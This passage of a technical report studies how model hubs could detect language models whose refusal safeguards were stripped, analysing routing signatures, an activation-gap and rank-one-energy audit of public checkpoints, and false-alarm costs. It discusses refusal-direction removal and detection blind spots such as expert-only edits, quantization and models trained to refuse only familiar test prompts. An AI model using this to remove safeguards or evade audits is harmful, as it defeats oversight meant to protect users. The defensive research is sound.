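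The size of the routing shift depended heavily on which matrices the training changed. The routers stayed frozen, but adapters on the attention matrices still shifted the routing noticeably, mostly in the first few and last few layers. Adapters on the experts alone shifted it least, so someone who edits only the experts may leave only a faint trace in the routing log.

Wang, Li and Li then tried to recover the signature without knowing the training data. They prompted the model with only an end-of-text marker, generated 5,000 passages of 512 tokens, kept the ten that looked most like memorised training text, and tabulated the experts the model used for those ten. For Mixtral, the best recovered tables had a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 with the true one.

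That number makes the method look better than it is. Expert shares are never negative, so two tables can have a high cosine similarity even when different experts stand out in each. The two rows in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.97 even though a tenth of the routing has moved. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first, is 0.89. The gap was much larger for Mixtral, where one recovered table scored 0.90 on cosine similarity and about zero on correlation. A tamper detector that used cosine similarity could easily pass a model whose routing had changed substantially.

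The recovered signatures also identified the subject of the training data better than the exact data set. Some resembled the model's routing on other code more closely than on the code it was trained on. This is a problem for finding stripped models, because a data set for removing refusals can consist largely of ordinary instructions and conversation. Wang, Li and Li did not test harmful training data, but its signature might be hard to distinguish from that of a general chat fine-tune.

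A routing fingerprint can also be too stable to reveal tampering. In *RouteMark*, He, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to recognise an expert that somebody had copied and disguised. They merged five image-recognition models into one, with each serving as an expert, and recorded the average routing score each expert received on several sets of probe images. For most pairs of different experts, the similarity between fingerprints was below 0.20. A copied expert's similarity to the original was still 0.958 after 4,000 steps of further training and 0.956 after 8,000, and pruning 30% of its weights left the similarity at 0.92 or above.

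These figures are good for proving ownership. But doubling the training barely changed the score, so one can infer little from it about how much an expert has changed, let alone whether the change affected safety. The exact numbers also probably won't apply to ordinary mixture-of-experts language models, because the merged models' routers blend the experts' weights for a whole task instead of picking a few experts for each token.

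### How much of refusal shows up in routing

Marbut and colleagues looked directly for refusal in the routing of three chat models. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through each model and counted how often each expert ranked first over the last five tokens. The difference between the harmful and harmless counts shows which experts a model favours for harmful requests.

In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts were equally common in both sets, but a few differed sharply. Mixtral had no clear group of experts that differed this way. The entropy in the table measures how widely the differences are spread across experts. Lower values mean that fewer experts account for them.

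| | gpt-oss-20b | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Entropy, top-ranked expert only | 1.42 | 3.17 | 1.66 |
| Entropy, all experts used | 2.20 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| Harmful requests answered, experts chosen by routing | 32% | 25% | 27% |
| Harmful requests answered, experts chosen at random | 12% | 23% | 28% |

Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's few large experts have to be generalists. In the other two models, the apparent concentration weakens when the count includes every expert a token uses. The top-ranked expert in gpt-oss-20b gets only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting just the first choice exaggerates the difference between them. A detector for these models should count all the chosen experts.

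The last two rows show results from a test of whether the experts that stand out in the routing also carry the refusal signal. For each selected expert, Marbut and colleagues computed a refusal direction from that expert's output alone and subtracted it while the model ran. In gpt-oss-20b alone, directions from the experts chosen by routing suppressed refusal better than directions from random experts. When Mixtral had a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, the experts chosen by routing did worse than random ones, at 4% against 21%.

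So a routing detector has the best chance of working on gpt-oss-20b and the worst on Mixtral. But gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, and the experiment made it answer immediately. Its routing during the chain of thought could be quite different.

The match may be poor because some experts respond to harm and others help produce the refusal. Marbut and colleagues think their counts may mostly identify the first kind. If so, routing has the same weakness as activations at the end of the request. After an edit, the model would still route harmful requests to the experts that respond to harm, and the log would look normal.

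Some of the refusal signal never passes through the experts. Subtracting a direction computed from a layer's full output suppressed refusal more reliably than subtracting one computed from its experts. When Marbut and colleagues restricted the expert directions to the same layer and token position, those directions recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and only 46% with one. The remainder presumably comes from attention or earlier layers.

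### Choosing an expert and what the expert writes

A layer's output can change because the experts' weights change or because the experts' own outputs change. Suppose a token uses two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs along some direction are 10 and 5. The layer's output along that direction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. In a second run, both weights are 0.5 and the first expert's output falls to 6, so the layer's output is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.

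Caruzzo and colleagues split such a change into two parts. The routing part is the effect of applying the new weights to the old outputs, here −0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5. The content part is the effect of the change in the experts' outputs, here 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. A log of which experts the token used would show no change, because it used the same two both times.

They measured both parts in seven models, comparing the same medical and mathematical questions with and without a worked example. The content part was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing part. In three of the models, they then added only the routing part while the model ran. This changed 3.1% to 4.0% of the tokens the model would have written, less than half the effect of the worked example. Random noise of the same size produced 58% to 74% as many changes, so most of the effect came from the size of the disturbance rather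 than which experts the router picked.

The size of a routing difference was also a poor predictor of its effect. Qwen3-30B had one of the largest routing parts relative to the expert layer's output, but that part was only about 2% of the activations passing through the model, the smallest share among the seven models. A fixed threshold on routing distance would therefore correspond to effects of different sizes in different models.

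These results come from changing the context while keeping the weights fixed, and none of the questions were harmful, so they are indirect evidence about tampering. Individual experts can also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that OLMoE experts with an identifiable subject usually ranked among the main contributors to the words they seemed to promote, and that in 80% of cases the router did not select them for unrelated prompts. But *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) found that most of the apparent modularity disappeared in a pre-registered experiment on Cohere's much larger Command A+.

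Since abliteration removes the component of x along the refusal direction r̂, the router's formula gives a more specific prediction for it. Leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply first, the router's scores change directly by

−(r̂ · x) Ψr̂

If Ψr̂ is large, the edit should visibly shift harmful requests toward other experts. If it is close to zero, the router hardly responds to the refusal direction and would choose much the same experts as before, though each no longer writes the refusal signal. A weight comparison would then find the edit, but it might not show up in the routing log. Routing in later layers may also shift for indirect reasons, which the formula ignores. An inspector can calculate Ψr̂ for every layer of the reference model before examining any suspect model, to find out whether routing is worth logging.

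## Audits of models found on public hubs

Most evidence so far comes from models that researchers altered themselves or from a handful of downloads. In July 2026, Hurtado reported what appears to be the largest test of internal detectors on public stripped models, covering 94 checkpoints. He found that combining the activation gap with rank-one energy separated stripped models from harmless derivatives better than either signal alone. This is the best available evidence that internal measurements can identify abliterated models on a hub, but the sample omits several kinds of checkpoint that a hub would need to handle.

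### The activation-gap ratio

The audit uses 500 pairs of prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts come from three public test sets, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Each harmless prompt is handwritten on a similar topic to its harmful partner and uses the same main verb, so differences in wording should affect the result less. Hurtado runs the pairs through the reference model and computes its refusal direction at each layer in the middle third.

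He then measures the gap in both models along the reference's directions. For a model M,

gap(M) = average over the middle layers of (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) · r̂

Both averages come from M's activations at the last token of the prompts, and r̂ is the reference's refusal direction at the same layer. The activation-gap ratio is

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

Suppose the reference has gaps of 2, 3 and 4 at three layers, and the candidate has gaps of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The averages are 3 and 0.6, so the ratio is 0.2, which suggests most of the refusal signal is gone.

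Abliteration also makes a model's activations smaller overall, which could lower the ratio without any specific loss of refusal. To check this, Hurtado rescaled every activation to length 1 and recomputed the ratio for abliterated models from two families. It rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so most of the drop reflects a change in the activations' direction.

### Why add rank-one energy?

The ratio is specific to refusal, so it helps show what an edit was for. But it can miss edits made with Heretic, which can remove refusal along several directions, and edits to reasoning models, whose chain of thought often determines whether they refuse. Hurtado found that rank-one energy stays high in both cases, though it can't show the edit's purpose.

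The two signals have different scales, so Hurtado standardises each one before adding them:

s = −(ρ − mean of ρ) / SD of ρ + (E₁ − mean of E₁) / SD of E₁

E₁ is the rank-one energy, and the means and standard deviations (SD) come from a reference population of checkpoints. The minus sign is there because a low ratio is suspicious. The table applies the formula to four invented models, assuming a mean of 0.6 for both signals and standard deviations of 0.4 for the ratio and 0.3 for the energy.

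| Invented model | ρ | E₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed along one direction | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.58 |
| Refusal removed along several directions | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Harmless fine-tune with a diffuse change | 0.95 | 0.15 | −2.38 |
| Harmless fine-tune with a concentrated change | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags only the two stripped models. A rule that flagged any ratio below 0.5 would miss the second one, and a rule that flagged any energy above 0.5 would wrongly flag the last model.

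Some of Hurtado's own arguments for combining the signals are weaker than this. For example, he notes that they are negatively correlated (r = −0.41). But stripped models tend to have a low ratio and a high energy, so the signals would be negatively correlated even if they flagged exactly the same models. The correlation's moderate size is a better reason to combine them, because it leaves room for each signal to catch models that the other misses.

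He also edited a model along a direction perpendicular to its refusal direction. The ratio stayed at 0.99 while the energy was 1.0, which he takes as support for using both measures. The energy correctly detected the edit, but the edited model still refused, and the judge found none of its replies unsafe. When he removed the refusal direction itself, the ratio fell to about 0 and the judge found 75% of the replies unsafe.

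### From 273 checkpoints to 94

Hurtado's registry lists 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's reasoning. To audit each one, he had to download its full weights, generate replies and compute both signals on one workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. He finished auditing 71 of the checkpoints he was testing for missing refusals.

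Qwen3Guard, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to classify other models' replies, classified 57 of these 71 models as uncensored. The other 14 still refused, and Hurtado excluded them.

Hurtado then added 37 derivatives as harmless examples: 26 instruction fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-tuned models. He labeled these by how they were made, not by their replies. For the 57 stripped models, he required both an unsafe verdict from the judge and a production method meant to remove refusals. He calls all 57 abliterations in his summary, but his criteria also admit models uncensored by fine-tuning, and he doesn't say how many of the 57 were made that way.

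To test the labels, he ran a second judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, on the saved replies of 59 checkpoints. It agreed with Qwen3Guard on 55 of them, although it checks for harmful content rather than refusals. In three of the four disagreements, the model complied but wrote nothing that Granite Guardian flagged as harmful. The labels therefore seem reasonably robust to the choice of judge, at least for models that had already passed Qwen3Guard's test.

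### How well the audit separated them

The table gives Hurtado's results with 95% confidence intervals. For the held-out columns, he set the threshold using all but one model family, tested it on the remaining family, and repeated this for each family.

| Detector | AUROC, all 94 models | Detection rate, held-out families | False-alarm rate, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 90% (81–96%) | 11% (3–22%) |
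| Activation-gap ratio | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 83% (72–91%) | 27% (14–43%) |
| Rank-one energy | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 72% (60–82%) | 11% (3–22%) |
| Google's scanner, baseline comparison | 0.66 (0.55–0.77) | 42% (30–56%) | 20% (9–34%) |
| Google's scanner, threshold check | Not reported | 35% | 6% (0–14%) |

The combined score has a higher AUROC than rank-one energy, but the difference is small and uncertain, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.09. The held-out results are stronger evidence for the combined score, because adding the ratio raised detection from 72% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate of 11%.

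When Hurtado set the threshold on all 94 models, the audit caught 53 of the 57 stripped ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. The four it missed were ordinary abliterations, not the multi-direction or reasoning models that had seemed hardest to detect. In his summary, Hurtado reports four misses for the held-out test, but the 90% detection rate on that test implies about six.

Holding out a family is a fairly easy test of whether a threshold will work on new models. DeepSeek's distilled Qwens count as a separate family even though they started from Qwen weights, so the calibration set can contain close relatives of the test models. People also use the same tools to remove refusals from different families, so a threshold set on abliterated Llamas could work on abliterated Gemmas simply because the edits are alike. Holding out a removal method would have been a better test of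 how well the audit works on new methods, but Hurtado did not do this.

### Google's scanner on the same models

Messenger's scanner did much worse on these models, which is unsurprising because he already knew that each check would miss certain kinds of stripped model.

Hurtado attributes his ratio's better performance to its use of a reference. Detection rises from 35% with the scanner's threshold check, which uses no reference, to 42% with its baseline comparison and 83% with the ratio. But false alarms also rise, from 6% to 20% to 27%. The average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models that pass is about 65% for the threshold check, 61% for the baseline comparison and 78% for the ratio. By this measure, adding a reference did not improve the scanner. The ratio may do better because it averages over a band of layers and uses 500 prompt pairs, while the scanner picks one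 layer and uses 16 pairs per concept.

The 42% may also somewhat understate how many models the scanner can catch. Hurtado says the scanner's baseline comparison measures separation relative to the reference, but he doesn't mention the check for whether the direction has rotated, which Messenger relies on to catch models like the abliterated Gemma. If the test left that check out, the full scanner might have caught more models, probably with more false alarms.

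### The harmless models it flagged

With the threshold set on all 94 models, the five false alarms fell on 3 of the 26 fine-tunes (12%) and 2 of the 9 merges (22%). Hurtado concludes that false alarms concentrate in merges, but five alarms are too few to establish this. If they had been distributed at random among the 37 harmless models, at least two would have fallen on merges about 35% of the time.

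Xu and Sheng's comparison of refusal-direction fingerprints gives some independent reason to expect trouble with merges. In five of seven base models, merges had drifted further from the original than quantized copies, adapters or fine-tunes had. This result applies only to the activation part of the audit, and their similarity score is a different measurement from Hurtado's ratio.

Models that have been made safer could cause more false alarms. In a separate test, Hurtado applied a published hardening method to an abliterated model. The hardened model refused every harmful request, compared with 12% for an unhardened control, but its rank-one energy was still 1.0. None of the 37 harmless models had undergone this kind of training, so Hurtado acknowledges that the 11% false-alarm rate is optimistic for a hub that hosts hardened models.

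Whether the combined score would flag a hardened model depends on the ratio. With the invented numbers above, a model with an energy of 1.0 scores 0.33 and passes if its ratio is 1.0, but scores 0.58 and fails if its ratio falls to 0.9. Defences that deliberately shrink the activation gap would raise the score further.

### What the labels hide

The 14 excluded models matter because a hub would have to decide what to do with them. They were a fifth of the 71 that Hurtado processed, and many were presumably failed or partial attempts to remove refusals, which could easily have high rank-one energy. If we counted all 14 as harmless, the false-alarm rate would be 37% (19 of 51) if the audit flagged them all and 10% if it flagged none. An inspector who only wants to know whether somebody edited the model would count flags on these models as correct, but one looking for lost refusals would not.

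The exclusion also means that **every stripped model in the sample had already failed a behavioural test**. A stripped model trained to refuse only familiar test prompts could have passed Qwen3Guard's test, and Hurtado would then have excluded it. His results therefore support using the audit to find models that a behavioural test would also find, but leave open whether it can find any others. They also depend on the reference model being genuine and on the maker not having trained the checkpoint to evade the audit.

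The labels for reasoning models are less certain. Hurtado limited replies to 256 tokens and removed the chain of thought before judging what remained. A reasoning model can easily use more than 256 tokens on its chain of thought, which would leave little or no answer to judge. He accepts that some apparent detection errors on these models may be labelling errors.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Of the 37 harmless models, 26 were instruction fine-tunes, the type of training that did the most damage in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Their experiments used three harmless instruction data sets to make 63 LoRA fine-tunes of seven chat models, and refusal weakened in 54 of them. Runs that differed only in their random seed had harmful compliance rates as much as 26 percentage points apart, so the data and settings together did not determine the outcome.

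In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found a similar problem in public models. They ran 15 benchmarks on small groups of derivatives and compared each derivative with the official chat model. On the combined score for harmful requests, an abliterated copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost 1.9 points out of 100, while a coding fine-tune of the same model lost 3.1 and a fine-tune for calling outside software lost 5.7.

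One abliterated model is not much evidence, and the official version of this one already complied with more than half of the harmful requests in Messenger's test, so it had few refusals to remove. But if Hurtado's harmless set contains models like that coding fine-tune, some of his false alarms may have correctly detected weakened refusals. Some of the harmless models that passed may also have lost refusals that the audit did not detect. Running Qwen3Guard on all 37 would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

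### Models missing from the sample

The audit's 57 stripped models are less than 2% of the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. Hurtado audited as many checkpoints as his computing budget allowed and did not draw them at random, so they may not represent the rest. The memory limit probably also excluded the largest models.

The audit's biggest omission is quantized copies, the most common kind of stripped checkpoint on the hub. Hurtado included no quantized models in his harmless set and doesn't report results for any stripped quantized models. The activation half of the audit would probably still work on quantized copies, since Xu and Sheng found that their fingerprints stayed 97% to 99% similar to the original's. Rank-one energy is more vulnerable to quantization. If rounding cut the first invented model's energy from 1.0 to 0.3, its score would fall from 2.58 to 0.25,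 and the audit would miss it.

A hub could instead audit the unquantized original and apply the result to its copies. This would save a lot of work, especially since 10a Labs found that three accounts had uploaded 52% of all the compressed copies. But the hub would need a reliable record of which original each copy came from.

Mistral models are also absent, although they were the third most common Western family in the 10a Labs count. The ratio could be unreliable for them, since Messenger found little separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Mistral's official 7-billion-parameter chat model. Dividing by a reference gap close to zero magnifies any measurement error. An error of 0.3 in the candidate's gap changes the ratio by 0.1 when the reference gap is 3, but by 0.6 when the reference gap is 0.5, which is easily enough to reverse the verdict.

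The results also depend on which removal tools were used. According to 10a Labs, Heretic produced 54% of the new stripped originals in the first quarter of 2026, but Hurtado doesn't report how many of his 57 models were made with it or how many of those the audit caught. In addition, 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, so the sample may well contain several models that one person edited in the same way. Hurtado's confidence intervals treat every checkpoint as independent and are probably too narrow if many are related.

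### Replication and other comparisons

Nobody appears to have replicated the two-signal audit. Hurtado offers his code and the list of checkpoints on request and plans a public release. A useful replication would judge replies from both the harmless and the stripped models, keep the models that still refuse, and include quantized copies.

*Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared weight measures on 44 public checkpoints, 23 stripped and 21 harmless. The size of the weight change distinguished the two groups little better than guessing. The concentration of the change within single matrices worked well but missed six stripped models. A measure comparing changes across components separated the two groups without error.

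These results mostly concern abliteration, and models whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning may be harder to detect. In controlled experiments, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a measure based on singular values only weakly distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66 (*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*).

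## False alarms and shifting baselines

The best detector in Hurtado's audit of public models caught 90% of stripped models in held-out families and flagged 11% of harmless ones. Stripped models made up 57 of his 94 checkpoints, so about 93% of flags would be correct with that mix. On a hub, where stripped models are rare, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong at the same error rates. People who monitor computer networks for break-ins ran into this problem decades ago.

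### Rare events in intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes two strategies from early work on automated intrusion detection, which began around 1980. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it can catch new kinds of attack. Signature detection looks for patterns listed in advance and tends to miss attacks that aren't on the list. Tamper detectors divide in much the same way. Coslett's identity check responds to any large deviation from the original model, while Hurtado's activation-gap ratio looks for one particular change, a weaker refusal signal.

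Both strategies have trouble when the target is rare. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but 9,999 healthy people also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

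Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is the share of models that are stripped (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

P(stripped | flag) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom counts all of them.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small office network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced that share only to 58%, so the share depended far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. The anomaly detectors with published results had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few detectors of other types came close, but Axelsson doubted their test results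 would hold on real networks.

### The same calculation for a hub

Suppose users upload 10,000 models to a hub and 1% of them are stripped. Hurtado's audit would flag 90 of the 100 stripped models. It would also flag 11% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 1,089, so fewer than 8% of the flagged models would be stripped.

| Share stripped | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
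|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 11% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 50% | 11% | 4,500 | 550 | 89% |

At a 1% base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate, for nine flags in ten to be correct. Hurtado's confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 22%, so the share of correct flags would still be only between 4% and 23%.

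A stricter detector isn't necessarily better. The threshold check in Google's scanner had a false-alarm rate of 6% on the same models, but it caught only 35% of the stripped ones. If it scanned 100 stripped models and 9,900 intact ones, it would produce 35 correct flags and 594 false ones, so about 6% of its flags would be right.

The assumed base rate of 1% is probably too high. Openly labelled stripped models and their copies make up a little under half a percent of the models on Hugging Face, and they can be found without a detector. A detector would be useful for finding mislabelled models, but their number is unknown.

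A flag is much more likely to be right when the models audited are already under suspicion, perhaps because of user complaints or the uploader's history. If half of 1,000 such models are stripped, the audit produces 450 correct flags and 55 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is stripped by D/F, here 0.9/0.11, or about 8, which raises even odds to 8 to 1 but odds of 1 to 99 to only 8 to 99.

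A clean result is weaker evidence in that queue that a model has not been stripped. The audit passes 495 of the 1,000 models, and 50 of those, about one in ten, are stripped. Among the 10,000 ordinary uploads, it passes 8,821 models, of which only ten are stripped.

The false-alarm rate might also be higher among suspected models, because a queue like this would probably contain many failed attempts to remove refusals, which Hurtado left out of his test. If the audit flagged all the failed attempts he excluded, its false-alarm rate would be 37%, and about 71% of the flags in the queue would be correct. That is still good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely.

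The number of alarms also depends on what the detector counts as one case. WeightWatch, the live monitor built by Zhong and Raghunathan, had a false-alarm rate as low as 0.20% on ordinary chats. On a service that handles a million chats a day, that is 2,000 false alarms daily. An operator who runs a fixed probe set once a day makes only 365 comparisons a year. The results should also be very consistent while the weights and software stay the same, since Messenger got identical readings when he scanned a model against its own baseline. The base-rate problem is therefore much worse for a hub judging other people's derivatives than for an organisation checking that its own model hasn't changed.

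### How many harmless models a test needs

No published test is large enough to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that a detector passes n harmless models without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Huang and colleagues perfectly separated 23 stripped models from 21 harmless ones. The usual 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is the rate at which a detector would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on the harmless models tested. For 21 models, that bound is about 13%. A detector that raised no false alarms on 21 harmless models could therefore still have a higher false-alarm rate than Hurtado's, and fewer than 8% of its flags on a hub might be correct.

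Showing that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 harmless models with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. The models also have to be independent and resemble what people upload. A hundred merges that one person made with the same recipe provide little evidence about models made in other ways.

Such a test would be feasible for a large hub. Google's scanner could process 3,000 models in about 33 hours on one data-centre graphics card, at 40 seconds each. If each model took up 16 gigabytes, the inspector would have to read 48 terabytes. Someone would also have to check that the harmless models still refuse harmful requests. Messenger's short test, which uses 20 such requests, takes two to three minutes per model, or 100 to 150 hours for all 3,000.

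### The people who read the alarms

Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would start ignoring all of them. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives."

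Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million malware detection system. The system raised an alarm, which a team in Bangalore passed to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. The paper says security teams often do this, because those that see many false alarms don't trust a tool to act on its own.

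Most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were what one interviewee called benign triggers, meaning that the tool had correctly found what it was designed to detect, but the cause was legitimate. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and their tools keep reporting it. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts couldn't safely turn the rule off.

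This distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier study, by Kokulu and colleagues in 2019, didn't consider false positives a serious problem. Neither study establishes how common the problem is. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, and most of the teams they interviewed were British and in the security business.

On a model hub, the detector would flag many models whose uploaders meant no harm. It might correctly detect weakened refusals in a customer-support model that was fine-tuned with no intent to weaken them. A model hardened against misuse can also have high rank-one energy, because its safeguards were strengthened rather than removed. If the hub recorded both cases simply as false positives, it would learn little about how to improve the detector.

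The analysts also distrusted tools that raised an alarm without giving a reason. Hurtado's audit improves on a single score because it reports the activation gap and the rank-one energy with each flag. A reviewer who sees high energy and a normal gap has reason to suspect an edit unrelated to refusal, though removing refusal along several directions can produce the same pattern.

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asked why security teams so rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. It argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new ones. Mistakes also matter more in security, where each alarm takes up an analyst's time, than in product recommendation. Normal traffic varies enormously, and an alarm that reports only that something is unusual leaves the analyst to work out what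 it means. These problems also affect a detector that reports only a deviation from the original model. A refusal-specific measurement at least has a clear interpretation, even if it is often wrong.

### What a review costs

Hurtado addresses the false-alarm problem by proposing that a flag prompt a manual review instead of blocking the release. This makes each error less harmful, but errors still take up reviewers' time. With a 1% base rate, reviewers would look at 13 flagged models for each stripped one they found. If each review took one hour, 10,000 uploads would require 1,179 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. Messenger estimates that testing a model by hand takes hours to days, so one hour is optimistic.

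The hub could automate most of the review by sending harmful requests to the flagged models. According to Messenger, running HarmBench, a public test set, takes 30 to 60 minutes per model. The following costs for 10,000 uploads are based on his figures and the number of flags in Hurtado's audit, and they exclude downloads.

| Procedure | Machine hours |
|---|---|
| Google's scanner on every upload | 28–111 |
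| 20 harmful requests to every upload | 333–500 |
| HarmBench on the 1,179 flagged models | 590–1,179 |
| HarmBench on every upload | 5,000–10,000 |

Scanning first and running HarmBench only on the flagged models saves almost 90% of the testing, at the price of missing ten stripped models. This is the best argument for using a detector with a high false-alarm rate. (The scan itself would take longer than the table suggests, because Hurtado's audit uses far more prompts than Google's scanner and also compares weights.)

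But the table also shows that sending 20 harmful requests to every upload takes less machine time than running HarmBench on those the internal scan flags, so a hub could reasonably skip the scan and start with the short test. The scan would then be useful only if it found models that pass the short test, and nobody has measured how often it does.

Whichever test comes first, a second one can bring the overall false-alarm rate down to 0.1% if it clears about 99 of every 100 harmless models that the first one flags. This is hard because both tests may wrongly flag the same models. A fine-tune that has accidentally lost some of its refusals could have a smaller activation gap and also answer harmful requests. Both results would be correct about the model's behaviour, but someone would still have to decide whether the uploader removed the refusals on purpose.

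Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace and were right 83% of the time. If reviewers judged flagged models equally well, they would confirm about 75 of the 90 stripped models and wrongly confirm about 185 harmless ones. Judging a network alarm is a different task from reading a model's replies, so these figures are only illustrative. Even so, a hub that removed every model its reviewers confirmed could easily remove more harmless models than stripped ones.

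### Quantization and other harmless changes

In practice, the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless changes people make to their models. Those changes vary over time, so the rate can too, although this report has treated it as fixed so far.

Quantization, the most common of these changes, seems to have little effect on activation measurements. Messenger scanned the official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts fell from 5.67 at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits. This 4.4% drop was the largest for any of the scanner's three concepts and is well within the 20% that the baseline comparison allows. A Dolphin model without refusal training scored 1.32 at both precisions, so quantization didn't hide the missing safety training.

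The drop of 0.25 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scanner's passing threshold, and Messenger suggests scanning models in quantized form to save memory. But he tested only two models, in an earlier round of work without confidence intervals. A model just above the threshold could fail after a 4.4% drop. The result doesn't cover rank-one energy, and the audit's false-alarm rate on quantized copies remains unknown.

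Ordinary fine-tuning moves the readings further. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmless fine-tunes that had kept their refusals still lost a median of 13% of the original separation at the end of the chat template. Merges may be worse. The audit's rough false-alarm rates are 12% for fine-tunes and 22% for merges. If those rates are right, the same detector's false-alarm rate would rise from 12% to 17% on a hub whose harmless uploads went from all fine-tunes to half fine-tunes and half merges.

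Messenger's baselines work only within a model family, because two safe models from different families can have completely different refusal directions. A new architecture can therefore make the old readings meaningless. Thresholds that need no baseline don't solve this. Mistral's official chat model is rated critical even though nobody tampered with it, and Messenger's advice is to block critical models or escalate them for review.

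A derivative can come with a different chat template from its parent. Because the refusal signal is clearest at the end of the template, different markers there could change a last-token measurement. Using the parent's template for both models keeps the text identical, but a model fine-tuned with another template may then behave unusually because the markers are unfamiliar. Running the suspect model with both templates would show how much the template affects the measurement, but nobody seems to have tested this for the detectors described here.

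### How malware classifiers age

Malware researchers call this kind of change concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which is the easiest to detect, from gradual and recurring drift. A new model family is an abrupt change, and an inspector can usually see it from the file. A gradual shift towards merging or a new fine-tuning method is harder to notice.

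The best-known measurements come from *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which tested two published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test apps were drawn at random from all three years, but 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

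Random mixing had made the test too easy. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training set. Stripped models probably also come in closely related groups, which is another reason for tests like Hurtado's to hold out removal tools and dates as well as model families.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

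1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malicious examples.

The second rule prevents a classifier from learning to tell old apps from new ones. A test of tamper detectors could break this rule by comparing harmless models from 2024 with stripped models from 2026, many of them made with Heretic. The detector might then respond to differences between model generations rather than to tampering.

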